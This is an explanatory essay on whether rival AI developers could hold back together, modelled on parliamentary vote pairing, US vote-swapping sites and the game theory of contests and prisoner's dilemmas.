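# Could rival AI developers stand down together? Vote pairing, vote swaps and conditional pledges as models

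## Why would rivals want to cancel out each other's efforts?

Matched restraint is an arrangement in which rivals each hold back some effort on condition that the others do the same. Suppose two neighbours support opposite candidates, and each needs an hour to get to the polling station and back. If both go, their votes cancel out. If they agree to stay at home, a result of 5,000 to 4,900 becomes 4,999 to 4,899. The same candidate still wins by 100 votes, and each neighbour saves an hour. Legislators, campaign donors and states with opposing armies have all tried similar bargains. The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are rivals too, and whether they could do the same depends first on what makes the neighbours' bargain work.

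Staying at home together works because each neighbour cares only about how many votes their side gets relative to the other. A neighbour who votes out of civic duty would lose something by staying at home, even if the other did too. IVN's *How VotePact Gives You Leverage Over the Duopoly* describes a way for American voters to avoid this loss. A Democrat and a Republican pair off, and both vote for a Libertarian, a Green or anyone else they prefer to the two main candidates. They give up only their effect on the contest between those two candidates, which would have cancelled out anyway.

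### Relative and absolute effort

Such bargains try to escape what economists call a "positional arms race". The economist Robert Frank describes it in *Social norms as positional arms control agreements* (1998) as an escalating series of investments that offset one another, made by rivals whose rewards depend on relative performance. Frank's examples include advertising wars and cram courses for the SAT, the American college entrance test. If every applicant takes the course, their ranking stays roughly the same, but all of them have paid for the course.

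Frank's *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) uses two imaginary choices to show the difference between relative and absolute value. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people pick the smaller house. The second is between four weeks of holiday while others have six and two weeks while others have one. Most people pick the four weeks. They judge a house largely by how it compares with other people's houses, but judge a holiday largely by its own length.

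Frank finds the same structure in military arms races. He argues that they happen because relative standing matters more in weapons than in the things a country gives up to buy them. If countries cared about relative standing equally in everything, falling behind in domestic consumption would hurt as much as falling behind in weapons, and no arms race would follow. So matched restraint benefits the rivals when they can put what they save into something whose value does not depend on beating each other.

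Scholars disagree about how much real spending fits this description. Kashdan and Klein object in *Econ Journal Watch* that Frank's case for widespread market failure rests on several shaky assumptions, including that leisure is much less positional than the spending Frank wants to tax. Their objection is a good reason not to label a whole industry's effort as waste. Most effort is partly relative and partly useful in itself. A cram course, for example, presumably teaches some algebra. A rough test is to imagine every rival doubling its effort at once. The effort is relative to the extent that this would change only how much they spend.

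### One contest, worked through

Economists call it a contest when rivals spend resources to influence who gets a prize. Corchón's *The theory of contests* opens with the example of two political parties that both want office and buy advertising to sway voters. The standard formula for a rival's chance of winning comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) uses a general form, in which the chance is some function of the rival's own effort, divided by the sum of that function over all the rivals. In the simplest version, the function is effort itself, so if one rival spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*).

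If the prize is worth 100, a rival that spends *x* while the other spends *y* expects to net 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. If both spend 25, each has an even chance of the prize, worth 50 on average, and nets 25. If both spend 10, the chances are still even, and each nets 40. If one spends 25 and the other spends 10, the bigger spender has a 25 in 35 chance, worth 71.4, and nets 46.4. The smaller spender has a chance worth 28.6 and nets 18.6.

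| | B spends 10 | B spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends 10** | A nets 40, B nets 40 | A nets 18.6, B nets 46.4 |
| **A spends 25** | A nets 46.4, B nets 18.6 | A nets 25, B nets 25 |

Two rivals each end up spending 25 if each does its best against the other. For a rival spending *x* against the other's *y*, an extra unit of spending raises expected winnings by 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)², so spending more is worthwhile as long as this exceeds 1. When both spend 10, it is 2.5. When both spend 25, it is exactly 1, and neither can gain by changing its spending. Together they have then spent 50, which is half the prize.

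These calculations are the same whether the rivals compete for the whole prize or for shares of it. *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (Dickson and colleagues, 2018) points out that the same fraction can represent either the chance of winning everything or a guaranteed share. For companies that divide a market, the share is often the more natural reading.

Rivals of unequal size have to be more careful than the neighbours were. An election depends on the difference between two totals, so taking one vote from each side changes nothing, but the rivals' chances in the contest depend on the ratio of their spending. Suppose one spends 30 and the other 10 on a prize worth 100, for chances of 75 and 25 percent. If each cuts its spending by 5, the smaller rival's chance drops to about 17 percent and its expected net gain falls from 15 to 11.7, so it would be foolish to sign. If each cuts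 its spending by half, their chances stay the same and both gain. What counts as an equal sacrifice depends on how effort turns into results, so the rivals have to agree on that first.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The table shows a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both refuse than if they both cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the story behind the name. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on minor firearms charges. Each robber is better off confessing, so both confess, and both serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

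The general definition ranks four payoffs from highest to lowest: the temptation to cheat a cooperator (*T*), the reward for joint cooperation (*R*), the punishment when neither cooperates (*P*) and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (*S*). In the contest, *T* is 46.4, *R* is 40, *P* is 25 and *S* is 18.6. Whether a rival expects the other to spend 10 or 25, it gains 6.4 by spending 25 instead of 10. Both therefore spend 25, and each ends up 15 worse off than if both had spent 10.

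Both rivals therefore benefit from agreeing to hold back to 10, but each would do better still by defecting, which means continuing the effort it agreed to hold back, while the other keeps the agreement. Taking turns at defecting would give each an average of 32.5, from 46.4 in one round and 18.6 in the next, which is less than the 40 each gets when both hold back. The incentive to defect assumes a single round. Rivals who meet repeatedly can respond to a defection in the next round, which changes the calculation.

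The robbers' story also involves a prosecutor, who loses two robbery convictions when both robbers stay silent. Cooperation between rivals benefits the rivals, but it may not benefit anyone else.

### What AI developers race with

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, or models close to them. Its main input is compute, the processing power used to train and run the models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's compute among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. All three uses draw on the same chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the developer Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and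 everything else. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Developers also compete by using research staff and, increasingly, AI that does AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, while people still chose most of the goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Those agents also run on compute, so compute and research labour are becoming harder to tell apart.

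Compute is also harder to withdraw than a vote, because a developer can redirect it to other work, whereas the neighbour who stays at home cannot cast the unused vote elsewhere. When OpenAI tightened security around one class of models in August 2026, the training compute allocated to that class fell by 59.2 percent in a week, but a rise in work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

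The larger problem with the comparison is that AI spending buys more than competitive position. A data centre built to keep up with a rival also serves paying customers, who want more AI output than they can get. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the supply of AI output is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. A pact to buy fewer chips would therefore hurt customers directly. A pact to do less capability research would hurt them later and less visibly, by delaying better models, and might free some chips to serve them in the meantime.

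Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build this into a model of two competing firms. A firm's profit is e raised to the power α*A* − β*B*, where *A* is its own capability, *B* is its rival's, and α is larger than β. If, for illustration, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, one step forward by the rival alone cuts the firm's profit by about 18 percent, which is reason enough to race. But one step forward by both raises both profits by about 10 percent, whereas equal increases in effort left both rivals poorer in the contest over 100. Development has no direct cost in the model, so if AI were safe, two such firms would have no reason to hold each other back.

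Danger gives these firms a reason to bargain. Fudenberg and Koh add a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good, and that becomes more likely the further the leading model gets ahead of safety. The neighbours' bargain saved an hour and the contest bargain saved money, whereas a bargain between these firms would mainly reduce risk.

That also puts the prisoner's dilemma in doubt as a description of AI, though journalists often use it, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether the dilemma applies depends on the size of the danger. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, restraint is stable and all-out racing is not. In between, either can be stable, and the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a related argument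 that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Its model gives a payoff of 1 for winning the race safely and 1 − *W* for losing it safely, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If *W* is small, coming second in a safe world is nearly as good as winning. Disagreements about whether rivals would ever stop are often about the size of *W* or the odds of disaster.

The danger also falls on people who have no say in the labs' decisions. In Gan's model, competing labs go too fast even by their own standards, partly because each wants the prize and partly because each bears only a fraction of the hazard it creates. In a hypothetical scenario where full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, Gan attributes 65 percent of the extra risk from racing to the contest for the prize. If the chance is 25 percent, that share is 44 percent. Even a rule that served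 all the labs perfectly would ignore the benefit to customers and the losses of everyone outside the industry. Counting the benefit to customers would justify less restraint than the labs would choose together, while counting outsiders' losses would justify more, and these effects would not necessarily cancel out.

### Three forms of arrangement

The neighbours practised mutual abstention, in which both sides withhold an effort and the balance between them does not change. Legislators do this when two members on opposite sides form a pair and agree that neither will vote. *Vote pairing* describes the practice in the British and Australian parliaments, where a member does not vote because an opponent cannot attend.

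In an exchange, each side does something for the other, and the total effort need not fall. One example is a vote swap, in which two voters in different places each promise to vote for the other's preferred candidate. Duke Today (2007) describes an American voter in a close state who likes an independent candidate best but fears that voting for the independent would let the worse of the two main candidates win. That voter backs the tolerable main candidate, and in return someone in a state where the outcome is certain votes for the independent. Exchange has its own prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with two people who each own a cap of the colour the other wants. Each would most like to receive the other's cap and keep their own too.

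A conditional pledge is a promise to act that takes effect only if others make or keep a matching promise. Any promise can be made conditional, including the neighbours' promise to abstain and the cap owners' promise to trade. In the contest, the worst outcome for a rival is to spend 10 while the other spends 25, and net 18.6. It can avoid this by pledging to spend 10 only if the other does too, provided that it finds out what the other is really spending in time to respond.

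## How do opposing legislators pair their votes, and what happens when one side cheats?

Members of Parliament (MPs) in the UK House of Commons vote by walking through one of two lobbies, where clerks count them and record their names. If an MP promises to stay away and then votes, their name appears on a public list, so the other side can find out the same day. That makes a pair easier to check than most bargains between rivals. Both sides can also easily agree on what counts as equal, since every MP has one vote.

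### How the whips arrange a pair

An MP who needs to miss a vote asks their party's whips, the MPs who get colleagues to turn up and vote with the party. In *Herding Cats…and Whipping*, Swayne (2018) describes this work from his time as a government pairing whip. An MP's freedom to be absent depends on the party's instruction for the day. Under a one-line whip, attendance is voluntary. A two-line whip required MPs to attend unless they had a pair. Under a three-line whip, attendance is vital, but Swayne would still look for a pair if a minister had to be overseas. He and the Labour pairing whip would match the minister with a Labour MP who also needed to be away.

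Whips can also refuse to let members miss a vote. *An obscure British parliamentary rule was broken* (Kuperberg and Nugent, 2018) recounts how the Labour MP Naz Shah could not get a pair in June 2018 and left hospital to vote, on morphine and in a wheelchair. When a rebellion threatened a close vote, Swayne cancelled absences he had already approved and called ministers back from abroad.

Pairs used to rest on long-term relationships between individual MPs. When one needed to be away, the other did not vote. Whips now arrange most pairs, and an MP usually does not know who they are paired with. Swayne thinks this change made accidental breaches more common, because the MPs had given no personal promise. An MP whose plans had changed would be at Westminster after all and vote without thinking. Swayne made offenders on his own side write "a grovelling letter of apology" to the Labour pairing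 whip.

A pair can last for one vote or for months. Andrea Leadsom, then the minister in charge of Commons business, explained the terms for new parents in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 18th July 2018* (2018). The government's whips promised to pair opposition MPs for their whole leave. An MP could still come in for a particular vote, and the pair would resume straight afterwards.

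*Pairing and proxy voting*, in Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, calls pairs private arrangements in which neither the Speaker, who chairs the Commons, nor the House can intervene, so a vote cast in breach of a pair still counts. No one has to take part, and the Scottish National Party refuses to.

The official record does not list pairs either. Pack points out in *Jo Swinson's pairing problem shows a wider problem with Parliament's rules* that it treats a paired MP the same as one who abstains or misses the vote because they are drunk. Voters can see who voted, but only people who know about the pair can tell that someone has broken it.

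### Live pairs in the US Congress

In the US Congress, a member who is present can pair with one who is absent, an arrangement called a live pair. The member who is present announces the pair and then withholds their vote. Two absent members can also pair, which has no effect on the count but puts their opposing views on record. The House dropped pairs between absentees from its rules in 1999 and now allows only live pairs. The Senate has no rule on pairing, but its customs allow both kinds.

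The best-known recent case is the Senate's vote of 6 October 2018 to confirm Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court. Steve Daines of Montana supported Kavanaugh but was at his daughter's wedding. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, who opposed Kavanaugh, paired with Daines by answering "present" instead of voting no. Both were Republicans, but a pair needs only opposite views on the question, not opposite parties. The Senate confirmed Kavanaugh by 50 votes to 48. If both senators had voted, the result would have been 51 to 49, the same margin of two.

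Kavanaugh would still have won by 50 to 49 if Murkowski had voted no while Daines was away, but her restraint spared Daines a choice between the wedding and the vote. Because a senator declares a live pair in front of the whole chamber, it is much harder to break one by accident, or to pass off a deliberate breach as an accident.

### Why most pairs hold

British whips deal with each other every day that the Commons sits, through what MPs call the "usual channels". They agree timetables as well as absences, so a whip who cheats on one vote puts other business at risk. The government has particular reason to protect pairing. *The Conservative pairing scandal is another troubling sign for Britain's democratic norms* (Bush, 2018) notes that MPs from any party can fall ill, but only the governing party has ministers whose work takes them away from Westminster.

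In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 23rd July 2018* (2018), the Labour MP Chris Bryant said that whips always tell off MPs who break a pair, because doing so also calls the whips' own honour into question. But when whips broker the pairs, one person knows where all the pairs are and has the authority to tell MPs to vote.

In the same debate, David Lidington, a cabinet minister, gave rare figures on how often pairs fail. He said the parties had agreed almost 2,000 pairs since the June 2017 general election and MPs had broken 66 of them, or about one in 30. Government MPs had broken 14 and opposition MPs 52, including seven broken by Liberal Democrats. Since a pair normally has one MP from each side, both sides had roughly the same number of chances to break one. Government MPs broke about 0.7 percent of pairs and opposition MPs about 2.6 percent.

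The count gives no failure rate per vote, because it treats a pair for one vote the same as a pair for six months. It does not separate MPs who forgot they were paired from those who broke a pair on orders, or close votes from those the government won easily. It also omits any case in which a whip told an MP to break a pair and the MP refused. The figures were the government's own, and when a Conservative MP suggested publishing such data, Lidington said that informal arrangements did not call for regular statistics.

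### The pair that broke in July 2018

Lidington was answering questions that day because of a single broken pair. On 17 July 2018 the Commons was voting on the Trade Bill, part of the preparations for leaving the European Union. Jo Swinson, the deputy leader of the Liberal Democrats, was at home with a three-week-old baby. The government's pairing whip had assured her party that Brandon Lewis, the Conservative Party chairman, would not vote either. Lewis missed the afternoon's votes and another at 6 pm, but he voted at 6.15 and 6.30, in the two votes the government most feared losing.

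The government lost the first of these. It won the second, on an amendment about a free trade area or customs union with the EU, by 307 votes to 301 (TheyWorkForYou, *Trade Bill — New Clause 18 — UK-EU Free Trade Area or Customs Union*, 2018). Without Lewis's vote, it would have won by 306 to 301. Leadsom said the government would take no further action on the vote because the breach had not changed either result.

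Freeman (2018) reported in *Jo Swinson accuses Conservatives whips of 'cheating' vote after pairing agreement broken* that Swinson called the broken pair "cheating", while Julian Smith, the government's chief whip, called it a mistake. Lewis apologised and blamed an honest mistake by the whips "in fast-moving circumstances". Leadsom suggested that the confusion arose because a pair can cover some votes and not others. Ministers said that Lewis had not known he was breaking a pair, and that the whips had asked him shortly beforehand to vote.

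The Times then reported that Smith had told Lewis and two other paired MPs to vote. According to LabourList's *Why does the pairing row matter* (2018), which quotes the story, the other two sought further advice and ignored the instruction. When the Labour MP Stella Creasy asked whether Smith had called other MPs, Lidington replied that every other pair that day had held. That did not answer her question, since those pairs would also have held if Smith had called the MPs and they had refused to vote.

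According to Alistair Carmichael, the Liberal Democrat chief whip, Smith also said in his defence that he had not known this was a "pregnancy pair". If so, the mistake may have been breaking the wrong pair. Carmichael replied that "a pair is a pair, whatever its purpose".

The timing also makes an accident less likely. Breaking a pair deliberately gains nothing when the government will win by 50 votes, but accidents can happen in any vote. Suppose one vote in 20 is close, accidents are spread evenly across votes, and deliberate breaches happen only in close ones. If 180 of 200 breaches are accidents, nine of them will fall in close votes, along with all 20 deliberate breaches. So about two thirds of the breaches in close votes are deliberate, even though nine in ten breaches overall are accidents.

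Breaking the pair late had a further advantage. Lib Dem Voice's *Tories cheat like a Vote Leave campaign over customs vote*, a partisan account, argues that if Lewis had voted in the afternoon, Swinson would have become suspicious and come in to vote herself, but by 6.15 it was too late for her to do so.

On the other hand, whips make hurried calls to everyone they can find during close votes, so accidents are probably more common then too. But Swayne, a Conservative who had seen plenty of accidental breaches, wrote five days later that nobody had yet given a convincing explanation for this one. The evidence makes a deliberate instruction more likely than a slip, though Smith maintained that it was an error, and Lewis may well not have known about the pair.

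Leadsom promised that the whips would in future tell MPs when they were paired and with whom. Peter Bone, a Conservative, wanted to go further and publish a daily list of paired MPs, or even bar them from voting. Lidington objected that a list could draw attention to MPs who were ill or having trouble at home.

### The one-vote majority of 1976

The broken pair in 2018 did not change the result, but a disputed pair in 1976 may have decided a vote. James Callaghan's Labour government wanted to nationalise the aircraft and shipbuilding industries, but the Speaker ruled that its bill appeared to give one company special treatment. Because of that ruling, the rules required a committee to hear objections from people the bill would affect. On 27 May the Commons voted first on a Conservative proposal to send the bill to such a committee, and then on a government motion to set the rules aside.

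Michael Heseltine, a leading Conservative, later told MPs that he had expected 303 votes on each side, according to Hansard (1976), the official record of debates. The Speaker breaks ties, and by precedent votes against changing the existing position. A tie on the first vote would therefore defeat the Conservative proposal, but a tie on the second would defeat the government's motion. The first vote was tied. The government won the second by one vote, after Tom Pendry, a government whip who had not voted the first time, voted.

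*Kiss of the Whips* (Cosgrave, 1976) gives a detailed but hostile account, which ends by comparing Labour's behaviour to tyranny. On Monday, Labour's whips asked for pairs for five ministers, and the two sides confirmed them on Wednesday. On Thursday morning Labour cancelled three of the five, too late for the Conservatives to bring back their own absentees. At 9.20 that evening the Conservative whips, who had seen Pendry around the building, asked for and received assurances about him. After the tie, Callaghan sent for the Labour chief whip, Michael Cocks. Pendry then voted, and his only explanation was "They told me to."

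Cocks's defence was that the two sides paired by numbers, not by names. He had forgotten that Fred Peart, the agriculture minister, was away. Peart's absence left Labour one MP further down than it had promised to be, so it could bring Pendry back. Cosgrave replies that whips had always paired by name, and that the Conservatives should not suffer because Cocks had lost track of a minister.

Accounts still conflict. Michael Foot, who managed the government's business in the Commons, denied any breach. Bush writes that an inquiry eventually cleared the government, whereas the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Newly declassified British Government archives from 1976* says it was apparent that a Labour MP had broken his pair. The dispute over numbers and names could explain why both sides believed they were in the right, but it does not account for the assurances that Cosgrave says the Conservatives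 received about Pendry in particular.

The Speaker would not intervene. Margaret Thatcher, then leader of the opposition, told the Commons the next morning that the trust behind the usual channels had been "temporarily destroyed", in an exchange reproduced in Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *HC I [Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Bill (Division)]*. Her party stopped pairing and ended its wider cooperation on Commons business. One Conservative MP said that an understanding about the pace of the Police Bill was also suspended.

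This hurt the government, whose ministers had trouble getting to meetings abroad. It also inconvenienced the Conservatives. A Labour MP claimed in June that Conservative members of the European Assembly were pleading for pairs so that they could attend its next session.

Callaghan offered a fresh vote, but it was hard to put MPs back where they had started. The disputed vote had already set the rules aside, so a tie would now leave them set aside, which favoured the government. Heseltine asked the House to instruct the Speaker to decide a tie the other way. There was no tie. The Conservatives lost by 311 votes to 297 on 29 June, according to Hansard, and within days Thatcher was speaking to her party's backbenchers about resuming pairing.

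Normal relations did not fully return. On 29 July, Labour MPs protested that three seriously ill colleagues were travelling in to vote because the Conservatives had refused them pairs, according to Hansard (1976). John Peyton, a Conservative, answered that it would be strange for his chief whip to order a member to miss a vote on a highly controversial bill.

A breach that doesn't change the result of a vote usually causes less trouble, but not always. In 1975 a Conservative whip apologised publicly for a breach, and both sides acknowledged that it had not affected the result (Hansard, 1975). In December 1996 three Conservative MPs were apparently each paired with both a Labour MP and a Liberal Democrat, so that three Conservative absences cancelled six opposition ones. *Pairing dispute turns into farce* (Abrams, 1996) reports that the opposition parties gave notice to suspend pairing from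 January. John Major, the prime minister, said that the government would have won comfortably anyway.

The 1996 dispute also shows how hard it is to police unpublished agreements. The Conservatives accused 15 Labour MPs of voting while paired, but 13 of them turned out not to have been paired. One of the other two said he had heard the bell for the vote and walked into the lobby without thinking.

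According to Swayne, personal pairing did not return after the 1997 election, because Labour had such a large majority that it could give its MPs time off in shifts. So a smaller majority increases both the demand for pairs and the temptation to break them.

### Voting by proxy

After the Swinson case, MPs pressed for proxy voting, which lets an absent MP choose a colleague to vote for them and does not depend on trusting the other side. Both MPs' votes are then counted, instead of being withdrawn as they are in a pair. Harriet Harman, a Labour MP, asked why a constituency should lose its vote because its MP was having a baby.

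A Commons committee had already found pairing "inadequate for new parents" in May 2018, according to The Conversation, and had recommended a trial of voluntary proxy voting. In January 2019 the Commons agreed to a one-year trial for MPs absent because of childbirth or the care of an infant or newly adopted child. An MP cast the first proxy vote on 29 January. The Commons made the scheme permanent in 2020, and in 2022 began a trial for MPs with serious long-term illness or injury.

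Proxy voting has replaced only some pairs. In 2018, some MPs worried that wider use of proxies would discourage members from attending debates that could change their votes. Others doubted that any list of accepted reasons for absence could cover every good one. A minister who has to fly abroad for a meeting still needs an opponent who will agree to miss the vote.

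## What do vote-swapping sites exchange, and why did a US court protect them?

Ordinary voters have also made deals over their votes, but in the best-known deals they trade votes instead of withholding them. In the US presidential election of 2000, Ralph Nader, the Green Party candidate, could not win, and many of his supporters preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. In all but two states, the candidate with the most votes takes all of the state's votes in the Electoral College, which chooses the president. Nader's supporters therefore faced a dilemma in swing states, where the race between Gore and Bush was close. A few thousand votes for Nader in Florida could make Bush president. In a safe state such as Massachusetts or Texas, where the winner was not in doubt, one more or one fewer vote for Gore made no difference.

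Nader's party would qualify for federal funding in future elections if he won more than 5 percent of the national vote, so a vote in Massachusetts helped it as much as one in Florida. A Nader supporter in Florida could therefore promise to vote for Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in Massachusetts promising to vote for Nader. If both would otherwise have voted for their favourites, the swap leaves the national totals unchanged and gives Gore an extra vote in Florida. If the Nader supporter would have voted for Gore anyway, the swap gives Nader an extra vote without helping Gore.

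Judge Fisher (2007), in *Porter v. Bowen*, used an imaginary swing state to show what such swaps could do. Bush has 49 percent support there, Gore 48 and Nader 3, and every Nader supporter prefers Gore to Bush. Without swaps, Bush wins. If all Nader supporters swap with Gore supporters in safe states, Gore wins 51 to 49.

The swappers are partial allies, unlike legislators who pair. They favor different candidates but agree that Bush is the worst, and both would rather have a Gore vote in Florida than in Massachusetts. Both still vote, and the deal hurts Bush, who has no part in it.

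This limits how much rivals who want to stand down together can learn from swaps. Two AI companies could make a similar trade by each leaving a market to the other, if competition law allowed it. That might help both of them against a third company, but neither would have to slow down. Swaps are more useful as evidence of whether strangers keep promises that nobody can check.

### Two sites and a threat of prosecution

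Alan Porter and Anand Ranganathan created votexchange2000.com on 23 October 2000, and William Cody created voteswap2000.com three days later. Users gave their home state and said how they meant to vote. Cody's site put Nader supporters from swing states in touch by email with Gore supporters from safe states, and the users then made their own agreements. Porter and Ranganathan's site worked similarly, but for supporters of any third-party candidate.

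Cody's site excluded states that only leaned towards Bush or Gore, states where Nader was not on the ballot, and Maine and Nebraska, which award some of their electoral votes by district. But it did not check that users lived where they said they did, and one person could swap several times by using several email addresses. The site told users that a swap was "just a friendly agreement" and that it was best to swap with someone they knew and trusted.

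On 30 October, four days after Cody's site opened, its owners received a letter from Bill Jones, California's Republican secretary of state. Jones told them that the site was "engaged in criminal activity" under the state's election laws and threatened to prosecute. They immediately turned off the matching system, warned the users it had matched that swapping might be illegal, and blocked visitors from outside California. Californians could not have swapped votes there anyway, because the site classed California as only leaning towards Gore.

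By then the site had matched 5,041 people. The owners of votexchange2000.com also turned off their matching system when they heard about the letter, although Jones had not written to them. Jones took no action against sites that recommended swapping but did not match anyone.

Cody, Porter and two people who wanted to swap sued on 2 November, but the trial court refused to let the sites reopen for the last few days of the campaign. Nader won less than 3 percent of the national vote. Neither side of the trade got what it wanted, as FairVote's *Plurality Rules Transform the 2000 Presidential Race* points out.

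### Why the court treated a swap as speech

In August 2007, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled on the merits that Jones had violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Judge Fisher wrote the opinion for a three-judge panel.

The matching systems gave users information, including the email address of a suitable partner. Anyone using them would also have understood that their creators supported third parties and disliked the winner-take-all system. Partners then discussed candidates by email, which is speech the First Amendment protects especially strongly. Fisher held that it also protected the resulting agreements, because people who swapped votes were expressing support for their candidates and concern that the electoral system might frustrate a majority.

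An agreement is more than an opinion, however, because the people who make it commit to doing something. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *First Amendment Right To Create Vote Swap Site*, the law professor Eugene Volokh supported the ruling on this point, arguing that the First Amendment sometimes, but by no means always, protects speech that offers or creates an agreement.

California could reply that buying a vote also involves an agreement. In *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982), the Supreme Court had said that states may ban vote buying, but it protected a candidate's promise to take a pay cut if elected. Fisher thought a swap was more like the candidate's promise because a swapper, unlike someone who sells a vote, makes no private profit and gets only "a marginally higher probability" of the election result they want.

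The state's lawyers had also more or less conceded that two people could legally swap votes without a website, so it is hard to see why introducing them to each other should be a crime.

### Corruption, the Electoral College and fraud

The government can regulate even protected speech to some extent. Fisher did not decide whether swaps were pure speech or "expressive conduct", meaning actions that convey a message, because Jones's threat failed the more lenient test that applies to conduct. Under that test, from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government must have the power to act, must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must restrict expression no more than it needs to. California said it was preventing corruption, subversion of the Electoral College, and fraud.

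Fisher took corruption to mean illicit payments. Neither site encouraged people to trade votes for money, and votexchange2000.com warned users that this was illegal. California had no evidence that anyone had done it, so closing the sites did nothing to prevent corruption.

Fisher also rejected the argument that vote swapping subverted the Electoral College. The sites did not let people vote in states where they had not registered, and each state would still give its electoral votes to the candidate who won there. No court had recognised a state's interest in preventing such subversion. Fisher saw no need to decide whether that interest was legitimate, because Jones's threat did not further it.

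California's best argument was that the sites allowed fraud. Users could lie about where they lived, trade the same vote with several partners, or break their promise about how they would vote. Turning off the matching systems stopped all of this. But the state had found no fraud from the days when the sites were running, and a cheat would have had to email and persuade each victim separately. The state also failed to show that milder measures would not work, such as the owners' suggestions of stronger warnings or a law requiring users to be honest about who they were and where they lived.

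Fisher added that sites could ask for a driver's licence or voter registration number, which might stop someone from swapping the same vote ten times. But that check could not stop a real Massachusetts voter from promising to vote for Nader and then voting for Gore.

### Is a swap a kind of bought vote?

In 2008 the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case before a larger group of its judges. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a dissent from that decision equated vote swapping with vote buying, which a state can make a crime.

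The comparison with vote buying has some force. Like someone who sells a vote, a swapper votes as another person wants in return for something they value. A Nader supporter would not agree to a swap unless a stranger's vote for Nader were worth something to them. Good motives don't make vote buying legal, either. Someone who paid Floridians $20 each to vote for Gore would be breaking the law even if they acted only out of fear of Bush and gained only a better chance of the result they wanted. If a state can ban that, it could argue that it should also be able to ban exchanging one vote for another.

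Volokh replied that the law treats votes and money differently in other settings. Legislators can legally promise to support each other's bills (log-rolling), and candidates can legally promise voters to vote a particular way if elected. The comparison with legislators is imperfect, because they vote in public and answer to the people they represent, while ordinary voters do neither.

A better reason to treat money differently is that a rich buyer can buy thousands of votes, while an honest swapper has only one to trade and must give up control of it to get another. This makes the panel's view more persuasive than the dissent's, but the argument depends on each person swapping only once, which neither site could ensure.

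The ruling binds federal courts in nine western states, including California. Courts elsewhere can follow it or reject it. In 2000 the secretaries of state of Oregon and Minnesota agreed with Jones that swapping was illegal under their states' laws, while those of Maine, Michigan and Nebraska disagreed. Of these five states, only Oregon is in the Ninth Circuit.

Fisher also left open whether a state could require identity checks instead of shutting a site down. Jones did not have to pay damages, because no court had ruled on the question when he sent the letter. The ruling protects people who promise to swap votes but gives them no way to make their partners keep the promise.

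### Promises that nobody can check

A voter who breaks a promise to swap leaves no public evidence, unlike an MP who breaks a pair. American election records show who voted but not how, so two neighbours who agreed to stay at home could check afterwards that neither had voted, but two people who swapped votes could not check each other's choices.

Ballots are secret because if voters could prove how they had voted, a buyer could demand proof before paying, and an employer or relative could punish them for their choice. This secrecy makes both bought and swapped votes unreliable. Any technology that let swappers prove how they had voted would also help vote buyers.

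The people who run Swap My Vote, a British site, ask users in their *FAQ* not to photograph their ballots. They require a verified phone number, and on polling day they send each user a link to tell their partner they have voted. This helps to show that the partner is a real person, but users still have to trust their partner to vote as agreed.

Swappers are also often strangers who may never be in touch again, so they lack the continuing relationship that protects most pairs in Parliament. Votebeat (2024) describes a Michigan pastor, Michael Mulberry, who voted for Kamala Harris and had to trust a partner elsewhere to cast a protest vote on his behalf.

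People worry that a swap partner may secretly support the other side. West (2017), in *Vote Pairing is a Cost-Effective Political Intervention*, argues that such a cheat would gain very little. West had volunteered for Make Mine Count, a site that matched Hillary Clinton supporters in safe states with third-party supporters in swing states in 2016. A Donald Trump supporter who posed as a safe-state Clinton supporter would persuade someone in a swing state to vote for Clinton. One who posed as a third-party supporter would take a vote from Clinton only in a safe state, where she could spare it. The most a cheat could do is use up a partner who might have made a genuine swap.

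A sincere third-party supporter has more reason to cheat. Someone who prefers the Libertarian Gary Johnson might most like to vote for him and have the partner do the same. One reader of West's post also pointed out that people vote out of loyalty, so a Clinton supporter in a safe state might not want to give up voting for her even though the vote could not affect the result.

### Later sites and their results

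Vote swapping grew after 2000. Fortune (2016) reported that Trump Traders, a site that sought swing-state votes for Clinton, had matched 40,000 voters by the day before the election. In 2024, Swap Your Vote matched swing-state voters who would reluctantly support Harris with safe-state voters who would cast a protest vote, often over the war in Gaza. The Forward reported that more than 11,000 people had taken part before the election, by the group's own count. Vote to Survive offered swaps for the 2026 midterms.

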